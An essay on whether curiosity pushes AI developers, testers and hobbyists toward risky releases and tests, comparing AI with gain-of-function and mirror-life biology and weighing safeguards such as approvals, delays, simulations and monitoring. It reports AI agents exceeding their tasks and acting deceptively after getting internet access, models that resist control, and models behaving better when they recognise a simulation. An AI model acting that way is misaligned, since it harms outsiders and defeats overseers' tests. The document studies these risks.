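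Hobbyists' motives are hard to learn from watching their agents, because people also pretend to be agents. Shambaugh cites an estimate by researchers at Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. There are still enough real agents that the last row of the table is the relevant one. If 10,000 hobbyists each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting up something harmful, about ten would do it. More curiosity would raise that number, but less curiosity would be very unlikely to reduce it to zero.

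### From one person to a company

In a company, a single curious engineer can't normally launch a model, because several people have to approve it. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the most pessimistic member of a group decides when any member can block a plan. If three executives must all approve a harmful release, and each would wrongly do so 5% of the time, the chance that it goes ahead is about one in 8,000 if their errors are independent. A shared curiosity that doubled each person's error rate would raise this to one in 1,000. The real figure is probably much nearer 5%, because executives of the same company hear the same presentations and gain from the same launch.

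The unilateralist's curse applies again between companies, because each can release a model without asking the others. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and curiosity would change the outcome most in a group this small, if the people in charge acted on it.

Companies also know about each other, which leads to the familiar argument that if they don't release a model, somebody else will. Suppose you are one of ten people who could release a harmful model, and the other nine each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing it. There is then a 37% chance that at least one of them will release it whatever you do, so your own release adds only 63% of the harm it would add if you were alone. That is still harm, so a person who cares only about the common good should still hold back. The argument can change the decision only if the person also gains something from the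 release, because the smaller harm may then be worth accepting.

That private gain could be money, fame or the satisfaction of curiosity. So people who give this argument as their reason usually have another reason they haven't mentioned. The exception is a company that believes the model would be safer under its own control than under a rival's, because then it matters who goes first.

### What AI leaders say drives them

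Among statements by leading researchers, one by Geoffrey Hinton comes closest to the strong claim. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that Hinton had said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The New York Times reported in 2023 that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, but no longer did.

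Hinton expected harm, set the usual justifications aside and named discovery as his reason. But he was talking about research, and he didn't say that he expected the harm to exceed the benefits. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Following curiosity is easier when the danger seems that distant. Someone deciding whether to launch a finished product next month is in a different position.

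In his August 2025 interview with Rogelberg, Hinton attributed curiosity to researchers and a focus on short-term profit to the companies' owners. He added that researchers don't start by asking what will become of humanity. This is closer to Hsee's worry about scientists who pay too little attention to risk than to the strong claim. The owners also make the final decision on a launch.

Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, said while launching a model that he wanted to be alive to see how AI turns out. But he didn't give this as a reason for the launch. He seems instead to have been consoling himself about something he thinks will happen anyway.

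Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also borrowed from Oppenheimer, though from a different passage. Oppenheimer said that people find deep things in science because it is possible to find them, not because they are useful. In 2019 Altman said that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström quotes both remarks to illustrate the belief that somebody else will build the technology if you don't. The remarks could also express curiosity, though Altman's doesn't mention a wish to know anything, and a person can believe that a discovery is inevitable without being curious about it.

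Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on the same methods, has given a different explanation. In essays and interviews since 2023, he has said that he was slow to take the dangers seriously partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. A person with this motive avoids believing that harm is likely, rather than expecting harm and accepting it in order to learn something.

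Disbelief doesn't explain the leaders of the biggest companies, as Häggström points out. Altman described the worst case in 2023 as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and both men signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. Häggström suggests four reasons why such people carry on:

- If they don't do it, someone else will.
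- Each company thinks humanity will be safer if it gets there first.
- Company culture encourages the belief that its staff can solve the safety problems in time.
- The market rewards speed.

Häggström's list of reasons doesn't include curiosity. He warns that speculating about other people's psychology is risky, and the omission doesn't disprove that curiosity played a part. But he supports the second reason with specific history. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Curiosity alone wouldn't have required a new company each time, since a researcher who only wants to know can learn just as much at someone else's company.

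Expected benefit also keeps most of these people outside the strong claim. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of enormous good may sincerely expect more good than harm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% risk of human extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model, because the risks add up over many releases. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all would fall below half after 35 releases.

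Another reason to doubt that curiosity has much influence on commercial launches is that developers can ask the model whatever they like for months before the public sees it, so they have had plenty of opportunity to find out what it can do. They can still learn from a launch what millions of other people will do with the model, which some may badly want to know. But a launch also brings in revenue and helps the company overtake competitors, which internal use doesn't do directly. Profit and rivalry therefore explain why a company would release a model, though curiosity better explains why its researchers would build one.

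### Tests cut short before a launch

Press reports suggest that OpenAI has rushed the testing of its models before release, which you would not expect if curiosity drove its releases. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting only days to evaluate new models, while some had had months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods.

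Some of the testers thought the testing was too hurried, though faster tests may be just as good, and anonymous testers often want more time than the work needs. A company eager to know how its model might fail would have been reluctant to agree to such a short timetable, so in these cases more curiosity from the companies might have left the public better off.

Rivalry is the simplest explanation. Some managers may also have preferred deliberate ignorance, as people do with medical tests and falling share prices. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since a manager in a hurry and one who dreads the result will both cut a test short. But the manager in a hurry should welcome a quick test that might bring bad news, while the one who dreads the result would find reasons to avoid that too.

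The two reports describe pressure to meet deadlines. Possibly, curious managers rush towards a launch because it is a more exciting experiment than a test, but nothing in either report suggests this.

### Staff who don't want to release

In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates there. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said the companies should stop training new models altogether.

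According to Mills, recent advances have shocked even the researchers, yet many of them want to keep the models unreleased. That counts against a simple link between being fascinated by a model and wanting to release it. However, Mills gives no figures for how many staff hold each view, and worried people are more likely than others to talk to a journalist.

The staff also told her that the motive they fear in their executives is profit, and they didn't complain that anyone was too eager to see what would happen. They may be wrong about the motive, since employees rarely know everything a chief executive is considering, but they work much closer to these decisions than outside commentators do.

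OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

One proposal is to keep the most advanced models inside the companies and give outsiders only certain products or results. This approach can yield a great deal, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But it would leave the models with the people most fascinated by them, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice if something went wrong. A researcher who wanted above all to see what the next model could do would lose very little by giving up its release, compared with giving up its training.

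If curiosity influences these decisions, then among staff who rate the dangers equally, the more curious ones should be about as willing as the others to cancel a launch but less willing to stop training. Money and rivalry would confuse this comparison, because training also keeps a company ahead. Researchers might separate these motives from curiosity by asking staff in anonymous interviews whether they would still want to train a model that their employer could never sell.

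### Releasing a model in order to learn

Some developers argue that release is a way to find out what they need to know. The gradual release of GPT-2 was an early example. OpenAI explained in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its original plan, although others had already published larger models, to give the community a "test case" of the whole process. It hoped this would be useful to developers of more powerful models. OpenAI later called the general approach iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly powerful systems and correcting mistakes along the way.

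The argument's central point is sound, because no team of testers can try everything that millions of users will try. Häggström himself notes that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its launch, and he concludes that testing before release can't establish that a model is safe. A developer could use the same fact to argue for a small release now, while models are still weak enough for surprises to be harmless.

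The numbers from the worked example show when this is right. A safe model brings a gain of 10, a dangerous one a loss of 200, and the chance of danger is 4%, so releasing to everybody at once is worth 1.6. Suppose the company first gives the model to 5% of its users, and that this always reveals whether it is dangerous. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of users, a dangerous model causes a loss of only 10 before the company withdraws it. The staged release is then worth

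0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 9.2

That is nearly as good as a perfect test that carries no risk. But suppose a dangerous model does all its damage as soon as anyone outside the company has it, for instance by copying itself to other computers. Then the loss is 200 again, the value falls back to 1.6, and the company has gained nothing by starting small. If the chance of danger were 10%, the staged release would be worth 8 in the first case and −11 in the second. The company would have to know in advance which kind of harm it was facing, which is one of the things it hoped to learn.

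Releasing a model's weights makes the problem worse, because a company can't withdraw them. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller to larger versions, so it could stop before publishing the next version but couldn't take back the last one. It offered GPT-3 through its own platform, which let it monitor how people used the model and cut off their access.

Häggström's objection is mainly about harms of the second kind. He thinks that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is small before they release a model, and that they haven't done so. He compares the physicists' report before the first atomic test with OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The physicists' report called for further work. OpenAI's report judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".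 In both cases the people in charge went ahead without knowing for certain that it was safe, and nothing terrible happened.

If no finite set of tests can rule out a dangerous ability, a developer may never be able to meet Häggström's standard, which would then amount to a ban. He would probably accept a ban on the most advanced models, since he wants strict regulation to slow their development. People who think the risks are much lower will see the prospect of a ban as a reason to reject the standard. The disagreement is largely about how likely a sudden and irreversible disaster is, and experience with milder harms can't settle it.

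Learning from a release also depends on how the developer responds to the results. OpenAI planned its release of GPT-2 in stages, so it could have stopped if the early ones had gone badly. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun also called his release an experiment, but he apparently hadn't decided what result would make him end it. After a bad result, he told the agent to be more professional. The release gave him plenty of information, but he didn't switch the agent off for six days.

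Developers may learn less than they think from a series of harmless releases, because each new model can do things the last one couldn't. AISI had run its agents with open internet access before without serious trouble, and it took that as a guide to how its July 2026 agents would behave.

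## Rules that keep curiosity from deciding

The operator of MJ Rathbun could have decided in advance what would make him switch the agent off, and asked a friend to hold him to it. Rules like this make it harder to do something dangerous out of curiosity. Many of them also limit risks taken out of ambition or habit, so a company can adopt them without knowing why its testers take risks.

Nobody has published a test of whether such rules change what AI staff do out of curiosity. The available evidence is indirect and comes from laboratory experiments and from biology, where scientists have argued about dangerous experiments for much longer.

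Curiosity questionnaires didn't predict who looked at unpleasant pictures in any of four studies by Yagi and colleagues, so using them to hire less curious testers may not prevent the problem. A questionnaire about dangerous tests might do better than one about curiosity in general. But a company that turned away curious people would probably lose some of its best testers.

### Predicting the harm

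In Hsee and Ruan's insect experiment, people uncovered fewer pictures if they first had to predict how they would feel. Such a prediction takes a few minutes and makes people pause before acting on their curiosity. But those people were predicting their own feelings, and a tester may feel fine after her model attacks a stranger's computer. She would have to predict what happens to the stranger, and nobody has checked whether that works as well.

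*Metacognition of curiosity* found that people underestimate how strongly curiosity will affect them. A tester who plans to connect her model for ten minutes may mean it and still carry on for an hour, so a timer that closes the connection is safer than relying on her to stop.

### Writing down what each result would change

Before a test, the tester could list the possible results and the decision each would lead to. If every result would lead to the same decision, the test might satisfy her curiosity, but it wouldn't help the company decide. The theory of the value of information supports this rule, but no one has compared teams that follow it with teams that don't.

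Almost any result might affect some decision, so it would help if she had to name the person making that decision and ask them beforehand whether the result would change it. The company could also check its old lists, which were a formality if bad results never delayed a launch.

This rule makes it harder to find surprises, because nobody can list the results of open-ended exploration in advance. A company could set aside time for testers to explore without a stated purpose, as long as the model has no outside connection.

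### Waiting a day

A delay gives curiosity time to fade. In Golman's puzzle experiment, far fewer people clicked through to a useless solution when the offer came a day later, though a similar experiment by email was less conclusive.

When staff at an AI company have only a few days to evaluate a model, a one-day delay may mean skipping a useful test. The company would lose less time by delaying only changes that give a model more access partway through a test. The tester has only just thought of the question at that point, and often nobody else has considered the risk.

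### Asking someone else

If the person who approves a test will never read the log, her curiosity can't influence her much. Kruger and Evans found that people are more eager for unwelcome information for themselves than for others, which gives this idea some indirect support. The approver shouldn't be the manager who promised a launch date, though, because he may turn down a necessary test to avoid bad news. An independent approver will usually know less about the model than the tester and will have to rely on the tester's description of the risk.

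Requiring several people to agree makes a harmful decision much less likely if their errors are independent, but it also blocks useful tests. If three approvers each independently reject 20% of useful tests by mistake, only about 51% (0.8³) of those tests go ahead. That loss may be acceptable for tests that could hurt outsiders, but it is far too high for routine ones. The rule also doesn't restrain hobbyists working alone, because they don't need anyone's approval.

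### Getting the answer from a safer source

A simulation lets a curious tester get her answer, whereas under the other rules she has to wait or do without it. She can run the model on an imitation of the internet, with a colleague's computer in place of the stranger's. If she still insists on the live internet, she either has a good reason to distrust the simulation or wants something besides the answer.

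AISI's later simulations, in which agents attempted attacks like those of July 2026, show that testing in simulation can work. It is less reliable with models that recognise simulations and behave better in them. Testing a weaker model first requires few resources, but a weak model's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave, as AISI found in July.

### What AISI changed after July 2026

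AISI says its staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber tests. It is building finer controls into its simulated networks and adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. Designers of tests should assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance how far it could get. AISI is also adding checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way, and is searching past tests for similar behaviour.

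The rule on internet access is a good way to counter habit, the most likely cause of the July settings, because somebody now has to give a reason for opening the connection. It will restrain curiosity only if somebody also rejects weak reasons, such as the general argument that real attackers have internet access. AISI's incident report doesn't name who will judge the reasons.

Monitoring can end a bad test early, though it can't stop anyone from starting one. Automatic blocking has an advantage over a human observer, who may want to see what the agent does next.

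### Flu viruses that spread more easily

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers usually use ferrets as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The researchers argued that knowing which mutations to look for would help countries spot a dangerous strain early. Critics doubted that the knowledge would be much use, and feared that the virus would escape or that somebody would copy the work.

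A US advisory board asked the scientists and journals to withhold some details but later supported publishing revised versions, and both papers came out in 2012. Meanwhile, flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, and then some researchers resumed the work.

The researchers gave a practical reason for their work, so the case isn't clear evidence that curiosity causes risk. It does show that timing matters, because the viruses already existed when the public dispute began and the board could only argue about what to publish. The long pause suggests that delay does little to stop an established research programme, even if it weakens a passing urge.

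The US government issued new rules for risky research on germs in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that the White House had also ordered reviews after several safety and security incidents in 2014. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a germ more harmful or contagious, for example, and could seriously damage society. The order also called for new rules, but Reason (2025) reported that officials had missed their deadline.

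The rules finally arrived in July 2026, in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They prohibit federal funding for such research and combine several of the safeguards above for borderline cases:

- Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal could fall under the rules.
- If it could, they must assess its risks and benefits with a committee from their own institution, which has at least five members and no conflicts of interest.
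- A national panel of independent reviewers then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases.
- If funded work unexpectedly turns out to be of the prohibited kind, the scientists must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

AI testers could adopt the duty to stop with few changes. It applies right after a surprising result, when a researcher is probably most eager to continue.

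The weak point is that the scientist who wants to do the experiment is the first to judge whether the rules cover it. Funding agencies check scientists' statements of this judgement. Each year, the national panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements that the rules don't apply, and a deliberately false statement can lead to a loss of federal funding for up to five years.

It is too early to tell whether the policy works. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, but agencies have until January 2027 to issue their detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until they issue it and the review system exists.

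The American Society for Microbiology objects that shutting down such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP that the government should spend money on safer laboratories and training instead. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another committee would fill. Even some people who want tighter rules find the new ones too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Vague rules may lead cautious scientists to avoid harmless work because somebody might later decide it was covered.

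### Biologists who stopped their own work

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made yet, would be built from the opposite forms. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass say they started working towards a mirror cell around 2018. They hoped to learn about the basis of life and to produce drugs that the body wouldn't break down.

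Adamala and Glass later learned that immune systems might barely detect mirror bacteria, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them. If mirror bacteria escaped, they might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. Adamala and Glass changed their minds, and in December 2024 they joined other scientists in publicly warning against the work. The two want as few limits on intellectual curiosity as possible, but write that curiosity "is not a good enough reason" for this work.

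Outsiders seem to have changed the scientists' minds. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes a USA Today report that Adamala and her colleagues became worried when biosecurity experts asked them questions about the project. They were enthusiastic until they saw the danger, and then they stopped without any law forcing them to. This fits Hsee's worry about scientists who pay too little attention to risk, but it counts against the strong claim, at least for these scientists.

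Other scientists have also stopped pursuing mirror life. According to Think Global Health, its contributors know of no scientist who still has the long-term goal of creating it.

But the scientists who stopped working towards mirror life gave up unusually little. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reports estimates that a mirror organism is 10 to 30 years away, so nobody gave up an answer that was within reach. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works with mirror proteins, says the individual molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful. Scientists can therefore keep most of the benefits, and Adamala and Glass can go on trying to build ordinary cells. An AI tester, by contrast, could have her answer this afternoon, and the skills that make her model dangerous may be the ones her company wants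 to sell.

Some scientists think the fear of mirror bacteria is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for bacteria evading the immune system isn't strong, and that several common antibiotics should still work. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, is among those who consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. Researchers can investigate Perrin's doubts safely, without making the bacteria. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work.

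Scientists also disagree about where to stop mirror-life research. Some would allow a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins, while others think it comes too close to a living mirror cell. Oehm argues against drawing the line just before the bad outcome, because even a small step across it would put the world at risk. For AI, this is a reason to set the limit at giving a system internet access rather than at its first attack.

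Voluntary restraint will become less dependable as mirror cells become easier to make, because more people will be able to make one and only one of them has to go ahead. BBC Science Focus lists "even just a curious scientist" with terrorists and rogue states among those who might one day create one. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

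### The faults that nobody finds

A rule that stops a curious tester may also stop her from finding something important. AISI says the July runs were the first time it had seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The accident was informative, even though any organisation that has had an accident has an interest in describing it as a discovery. If AISI had blocked internet access, developers might have learned about the behaviour later, perhaps from customers.

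In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, the test brought a net gain of 6 when the model had a 4% chance of being dangerous and a net loss of 8 when the chance was 30%. On these numbers, a rule that blocks both kinds of test does more good than harm only if it stops more than three bad tests for every four good ones. Even a fairly crude rule can therefore be worthwhile where bad tests are common, but not where they are rare.

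Organisations will find it hard to strike this balance, because managers are likely to tighten the rules after an accident and may never learn which faults the tighter rules kept people from finding. Adamala and Glass say that many breakthroughs in their own field were unforeseen and needed scientists who were free to follow their interests. An AI company could estimate what it would miss under tighter rules by recording whether each serious fault was found in a planned test or because somebody was curious. If curiosity accounts for most of them, the company should be slow to require a stated purpose for every test, and should rely more on limiting what the model can access.
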